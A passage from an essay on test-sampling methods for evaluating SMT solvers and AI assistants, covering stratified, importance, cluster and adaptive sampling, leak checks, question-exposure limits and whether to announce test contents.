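The contest kept using every eligible problem until 2018. *The SMT Competition 2015–2018* (Weber, Conchon and colleagues, 2019) explains the policy by quoting the 2013 evaluation, which found that random selection "significantly lessens" a contest's ability to identify the best solvers.

In 2019 the organisers went back to random selection. Their rules, *14th International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2019)* (Hadarean, Hyvarinen and colleagues, 2019), give two reasons. Running every problem had made the results more predictable, which seemed to suit an evaluation better than a competition. It had also used a lot of computing time on problems that did not distinguish between solvers. In 2018, 78% of the 258,741 problems in the main track were solved by every solver that supported the relevant logic.

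Wasted computing time is a stronger reason to depart from a plain random draw than predictable winners, which may bore an audience but don't hinder someone who wants to know which solver is better. If the evaluator removes the 78% of problems that every solver solves and draws 200 from the rest, a solver that can solve 95% of the library fails to finish ahead of its 94% rival in about one draw in ten, down from nearly one in three.

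However, the scores no longer estimate Φ for the whole library. On the remaining problems, the two solvers would average 77% and 73%. An evaluator can recover the original figures by adding back the excluded 78% at its proper weight, provided the solvers still solve those problems.

At a seminar in October 2025, organisers of 15 automated reasoning contests, including SMT-COMP and CASC, discussed how to choose problems. *Competitions and Empirical Evaluations in Automated Reasoning*, by Fichte, Järvisalo and colleagues, reports that they agreed that no universal method guarantees robust and fair results, and that good practice depends on a contest's goals. They wanted each organiser to justify their selection of problems and to reduce overfitting to it.

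### Giving every system the same draw

SMT-COMP gives all the solvers in a division the same problems, but in 2013 it found that luck still affected the rankings. The rankings would have been even less reliable if the solvers had been given different problems.

Suppose one assistant succeeds on 80% of users' requests and another on 78%, and each gets the same result whenever a request is repeated. Both succeed on 75% of requests, only the better one succeeds on 5%, and only the other succeeds on 3%. If each gets its own 100 random requests, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 5.8 points. If both get the same 100, the requests on which they agree cancel out, and the standard error is 2.8 points.

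The calculation uses the difference in score on each request, which is 1, 0 or −1. Its average is 0.02 and its variance is 0.05 + 0.03 − 0.02², or about 0.08. Dividing the variance by 100, the number of requests, and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.028. For a true difference of 2 points to equal 1.96 standard errors, the evaluator needs about 765 shared requests, or about 3,200 separate ones for each assistant.

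Sharing the draw removes only the luck that both systems have in common. If one assistant instead had an 80% chance of success on every request and the other a 78% chance, their successes would be independent, and sharing the draw would not help.

Anastacio (2026), in *Sampling strategies in automated algorithm configuration*, tested how few problems from a set one must run to identify the faster of two solvers. The experiments used past results from four sets of problems, three of them from contests. A baseline that ran a random 20% of the problems identified the faster solver in 89% to 100% of the pairs, depending on the set.

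Better methods chose the problems that, judging by past results, would be most informative for the time they took. They stopped when a paired test gave enough evidence of a difference between two solvers. One such test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, ranks the differences between the solvers by size and checks whether those in one direction outweigh those in the other. On results from the 2020 SAT Competition, the best of these methods reached 97.1% accuracy with about 5% of the full running time.

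Random selection did worse when the solvers performed similarly. Among the ten best solvers in the 2020 data, the accuracy of the 20% baseline fell by more than ten points. Drawing problems at random until the Wilcoxon test gave an answer was still 94.4% accurate, but took 37% of the running time. On the one set where solvers finished nearly all the problems within the time limit, none of the more sophisticated selection methods was clearly better than random selection. Much of their benefit elsewhere probably came from avoiding problems that neither solver could finish.

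### Comparing one year with another

Systems from different years often can't be tested on the same random draw. If an assistant improves from 76% to 79%, and each year's test uses its own 100 random requests, the standard error of the change is 5.9 points, about twice the improvement. Reusing last year's requests removes some of this noise, but a fixed set becomes less useful over time. Developers may learn it, users' needs may change, and strong systems may pass every request in it.

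If the old system still runs, the evaluator can test it on the new draw alongside its successor. SMT-COMP's organisers did this in their 2013 evaluation with solvers going back to 2010, because they said changes in both the solvers and the problems had "muddied" earlier comparisons. They did not repeat this in 2014. The new cluster had different hardware, so they would have had to rerun the 2012 solvers, and they doubted that the cluster could handle twice the work. With a commercial AI model, the developer may have withdrawn the old version.

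When the old system is no longer available, the evaluator can keep part of last year's sample secret and mix it with new requests. The old part allows a direct comparison, and a much higher score on it than on the new part would suggest a leak. This check needs a fairly large test, however. With 50 requests of each kind, the standard error of the gap is about 8.5 points, so only a severe leak would show. With 500 of each, the standard error is 2.7 points.

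### Dividing the pool before the draw

In a plain draw of 100 requests, the number from each part of the pool varies by chance. In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the pool into groups, called strata, and draws a set number at random from each. If these numbers match the groups' shares of use, the plain average is still an unbiased estimate of Φ, and differences between the groups no longer add noise.

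The benefit depends on how well the groups predict the scores. Suppose the evaluator draws 53 requests from the 100 most common kinds and 47 from all the others. The specialist, which solves exactly those 100 kinds, always scores 53%, with no sampling error. But for the assistant that succeeds on 90% of common requests and 60% of the others, the standard error falls only from 4.3 to 4.0 points.

SMT-COMP stratified its 2012 selection by the source of the problems. Of the 200 problems in a division, 170 were to come from industry, 20 from people who wrote them to test something, and 10 from random generators. These quotas reflect a judgement about which problems matter, so they help define p as well as reduce noise.

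Such judgements do not always affect who wins. From 2016 to 2018, SMT-COMP gave less weight to large families of similar problems. According to Hadarean and colleagues, counting every problem equally would have changed the winner in 7 of 139 divisions. After they corrected a mistake in how the scoring programs identified families, only one winner changed.

Grouping exercises by difficulty often helps, because difficulty predicts scores. For 2014, SMT-COMP's organisers had planned to sort problems into five levels by how long the best solver had taken in 2013, and to draw about equally from each. If the levels contain different numbers of problems, drawing equally changes the average score, so the evaluator has to weight each level by its share of all the problems.

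Suppose 80% of requests are easy and 20% are hard, and an assistant handles 98% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones. Its Φ is 86.4%. The table shows three ways to choose 100 requests.

| Method | Easy requests | Hard requests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random draw | About 80 | About 20 | 3.4 points |
| Strata in proportion to use | 80 | 20 | 2.5 points |
| More hard requests, with corrected weights | 53 | 47 | 2.1 points |

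The last method puts more runs where results are less certain. The best number of runs for each group is proportional to the group's share of use times the standard deviation of its scores, a rule called Neyman allocation. Correcting for this uneven sampling is essential, because the plain average of these 100 scores would be about 71%. The evaluator also has to know in advance how difficult the requests are, and a request that is hard for one system may be easy for another. A poor guess makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as the weights are right.

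### Looking harder at rare dangers

An evaluator may also want to draw exercises more often than their share of use if failing them would be serious. Suppose 20 dangerous kinds of request, such as questions about overdoses, together make up 0.1% of use. A plain random draw of 100 requests will contain none of them about 90% of the time.

The evaluator could instead draw 30 requests from the dangerous group and 70 from the rest, then weight the two averages at 0.1% and 99.9%. For an assistant with a Φ of 76%, the standard error rises from 4.3 to 5.1 points. In return, the evaluator gets 30 chances to see a dangerous mistake. If the assistant makes none, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate on such requests is below about 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 runs without a failure.

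Importance sampling means drawing from one distribution and reweighting the results to match another. The Hansen–Hurwitz formula is one way to do it. If each draw in this example has a 30% chance of coming from the dangerous group, the formula is still unbiased, but its standard error is 7.1 points. The error is this large because the number of ordinary requests varies from test to test, and each success on one counts for about 1.4 points. Fixing the split at 30 dangerous and 70 ordinary requests removes this variation. Giving an exercise a much smaller chance of being drawn than its weight in the target distribution causes larger errors, as in Basu's story of the elephants.

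### Drawing whole groups

Sometimes it is cheaper to draw exercises in groups. A company might pick 20 conversations at random and test five requests from each, which is called cluster sampling. Requests from the same conversation tend to resemble one another, so they contain less information than 100 separate draws. If each cluster has m exercises and the correlation between scores within a cluster is ρ, the variance is larger by a factor of

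1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With five requests per conversation and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2. The standard error for the assistant with a Φ of 76% rises from 4.3 to 6.3 points.

This can still be good value. If a grader's time costs €10 for reading a conversation and €1 for grading each request, the 20 conversations cost €300. For the same money, the company could grade one request from each of only 27 conversations, with a standard error of 8.2 points.

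### Twenty certain requests and eighty drawn ones

A test can also combine part of a top-n list with a random draw. In the example with 10,000 kinds of request, the 20 most common make up 37% of use. The evaluator always includes these, weights each by its share of use, and draws the other 80 at random from the remaining 63%, in proportion to p.

Take a generalist that always solves 80% of requests and always fails the rest, with the same success rate inside and outside the top 20. With 100 plain draws, the standard error of its score is 0.040. In the mixed test, the 20 certain requests add no error, because the evaluator measures them exactly. The remaining error comes from the 80 draws and counts for only 63% of the score:

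0.63 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 80) = 0.028.

A plain random test would need about 200 draws to be as precise. Even if everyone knows the 20 requests that are certain to be included, a system that solves only those will score 37%, which is the correct score.

The mixed test works less well when results vary from run to run. If the generalist instead has an 80% chance of success on every request, the standard error rises to 0.059, because a single run of the most common request determines 10.2% of the score. The evaluator can reduce this error by using 39 runs for the 20 most common requests, with ten for the most common and one for each of the 14 least common of these, and drawing the other 61 at random. This brings the standard error back to 0.040, so for this generalist the mixed test is no better than a plain random draw.

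### Choosing the next exercise from the last answer

All these methods choose the exercises before the test starts. An adaptive test instead chooses each exercise based on the earlier results, giving harder ones to a system that keeps succeeding and easier ones to a system that keeps failing.

Most adaptive tests rely on item response theory, a set of statistical models from educational testing. In a common version, the probability that a system with ability θ solves an exercise is

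P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here b is the exercise's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The information an exercise gives about θ is a²P(1 − P), which is largest when P is 0.5. An exercise the system has a 95% chance of solving gives less than a fifth as much information as an equally discriminating one at 50%.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied this to language models. They used the results of 102 models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of questions in six benchmarks, then tested six other models at many points during training. After each answer, their method updates the estimate of θ and picks the unused question with the most information.

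On MMLU, the method beat random samples fifty times as large. Its scores predicted a model's rank on a related benchmark more accurately and varied less from one stage of training to the next. The gains over other careful methods were more mixed. Compared with tinyBenchmarks, which uses a fixed set of 100 questions per benchmark, it cut the average error in predicting a model's rank only from 9.8 to 8.7 places, but cut the measure of fluctuation from 30.5 to 6.1.

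These are large improvements for a developer who wants to follow a model's training cheaply, but the result estimates ability, not Φ. To turn that estimate into a success rate, an evaluator would have to predict P for every exercise in the pool and average the predictions with weights p. This works only if one ability explains the results reasonably well, so it would fail badly for the specialist, whose results depend on how common a request is rather than how difficult it is.

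Fixed tests can also fail to separate models of different ability, a problem that Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) try to address in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*. They report that Claude Opus and Qwen Plus scored 91.3% and 90.4% on the science test GPQA, but were more than 20% apart on a harder successor. Their method starts with a bank of exercises of known difficulty. If a new model is too strong or too weak for the bank, a search program makes new exercises that the model passes about half the time, and nine reference models help place them on the bank's difficulty scale.

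The new exercises combine a basic request with up to three complications, such as a limit on length. For instruction following, 823 basic requests and 83 complications allow about 76 million combinations with three complications, before the program removes incompatible ones. With so many combinations, it is hard to prepare for the exercises one by one, and the scale can be extended instead of becoming outdated. But if the original test matched what a buyer needs, two systems that score 91% and 90% on it are about equally useful to that buyer, however much they differ on harder questions.

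### How adaptive tests become predictable

Always picking the most informative exercise is a fixed rule, just like picking the most probable one. Every system starts with the same estimated ability, so every system gets the same first exercise. Later exercises depend on the system's answers, but the same highly discriminating ones tend to recur, and anyone who knows the values of a and b can work out which ones they are.

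Some of Anastacio's methods have a stronger form of this weakness. They rank all the problems once, from past results, so the order does not depend on how the new solver does. On one set of problems, such a ranking combined with the Wilcoxon test always identified the faster solver, and typically needed only six problems. If a contest's past results were public, entrants could calculate which six and prepare for them.

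This happened in 1994 with the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a test for applicants to American graduate schools. Its owner, the Educational Testing Service (ETS), had recently introduced an adaptive computer version that people could take on many different days. The coaching company Kaplan sent a group of employees to take it and memorise the questions. They could reconstruct much of the question stock because it was limited and the computer used some questions very often. ETS briefly suspended the computerised test, reduced the number of sittings and sued Kaplan.

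In 1985, Sympson and Hetter had already proposed a partial remedy, which limits how often each question appears, as part of the work on an adaptive aptitude test for the US military. When the computer picks a question as the most informative, it decides at random whether to use it. If it doesn't use the question, it moves on to the next most informative one.

Suppose no more than 20% of people should see any one question, but the computer would pick a certain question for 80% of them. That question is then given a 25% chance of being shown each time it is picked, because 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. Holding it back makes the computer pick other questions more often, so the testing body has to simulate the test repeatedly and adjust the chances until every question stays within the limit. If each person answers 30 questions, the testing body also needs a stock of at least 150 to meet the 20% limit.

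Testing bodies have widely used this method and later versions of it, with some loss of precision. It would protect a test of AI systems less well. With a limit of 20% across all systems, the few strongest may still get nearly the same hard questions. A developer may also be able to take the test many times, and a question that appears in 20% of tests has a 99% chance of coming up at least once in 20 independent attempts.

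An evaluator may not need adaptive selection to get much of its benefit. Hofmann and colleagues found that scoring with item response theory improved the prediction of ranks, while the choice of questions mainly reduced the fluctuations. The evaluator could therefore score a random sample with item response theory, accepting more noise so that developers cannot predict the questions.

### When to announce the exercises

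Some tests serve a purpose other than estimating Φ. Software developers often keep a list of cases that once went wrong and run all of them after each change. These regression tests should stay the same, because they check whether something that used to work has stopped working. A fresh random sample would miss most of the old faults. It does no harm that the developers know which cases are on the list.

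A random draw is also less suitable for checking minimum requirements. Suppose a regulator lists 30 situations that a bank's assistant must handle properly, such as a customer reporting a stolen card. The assistant has to handle every one, so the evaluator has to test all 30. The relevant measure is worst-case performance, which Hernández-Orallo notes is harder to raise by doing well on many easy problems and badly on difficult ones.

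Developers deserve to know the requirements, but the evaluator can still keep the wording of the test requests secret and vary it. One success per situation is weak evidence if results vary between runs. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate in a situation is below 5%, the evaluator needs 59 runs without a failure, or 1,770 runs for 30 situations.

Some failures are so rare that even a much larger random sample would probably miss them. The least common of the 10,000 kinds of request makes up about 0.001% of use, so a plain draw would need about 290,000 requests to have a 95% chance of including it. If that request comes from somebody in danger, the evaluator should put it on a list of compulsory exercises and report the result separately, because even a total failure would barely change Φ at the request's proper weight.

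### Can announcing the questions lead to more learning?

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, by the economist Edward Lazear (2006), gives another argument for announcing what a test contains, by analogy with police who can watch only part of a road. If the police are too few and hide at random, drivers will accept the small risk of a fine and speed everywhere. If the police announce where they are, drivers will at least slow down there. With enough police or high enough fines, hiding is better because drivers slow down everywhere.

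The same reasoning applies to tests. Suppose a company tests a developer's assistant on 100 requests and pays the developer €1,000 for each one the assistant handles. The pool has 10,000 kinds of request, all equally likely, and the developer can add support for any one kind at a fixed cost. Adding a kind earns €1,000 if the company has announced that it will be on the test, but an average of €10 if the company draws the 100 kinds at random.

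When adding a kind costs €5, the random test is far better, because the developer will add all 10,000 kinds instead of only the 100 on the list. When it costs €50, the announced test is better, because the developer will still add the 100 listed kinds but has no reason to add any for the random test. Lazear concluded that announcing the questions suits pupils who find learning hard, while keeping them secret suits those who learn easily.

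The case for announcing is weaker when some requests are more common than others. With the 1/k weights and 100 draws in proportion to p, adding the k-th most common kind earns the developer about €10,200/k on average. The developer adds every kind that earns more than it costs.

| Cost of adding one kind | Announced top-100 list | Random draws in proportion to p |
|---|---|---|
| €20 | 100 kinds, 53% of use | 510 kinds, 70% of use |
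| €50 | 100 kinds, 53% of use | 204 kinds, 60% of use |
| €200 | 100 kinds, 53% of use | 51 kinds, 46% of use |
| €1,500 | None | 6 kinds, 25% of use |

The list does better only when adding a kind costs between about €100 and €1,000. Even in that range, its advantage is smaller than in the example with equal weights, where a random test could produce no learning at all.

Lazear's assumption that people respond to the expected reward fits commercial developers at least as well as it fits pupils. His model also assumes that somebody who prepares for an announced question learns something worth knowing, which fits AI systems less well. An assistant with a stored answer to one exact wording may have gained almost nothing, so the company would have to announce kinds of request and test them with new wordings.

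The simple version above also assumes that a model learns each kind of request separately and that each takes its own effort. But training a language model on one kind of request often improves its answers to others, and a better model may handle thousands of new kinds at once. Under a random test, a developer has good reason to make such a general improvement if one is available, even if adding the same kinds one at a time would take too much effort. Under an announced test, the developer may find it easier to prepare for the list.

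Lazear asked which test produces the most learning, but a test can produce a lot of learning and still give a poor estimate of Φ. A company that wants both learning and a good estimate could pay for progress on an announced list of important requests that are hard for the assistant to learn, such as those in a language that few customers speak, and use a separate random sample to measure how well the assistant does overall.
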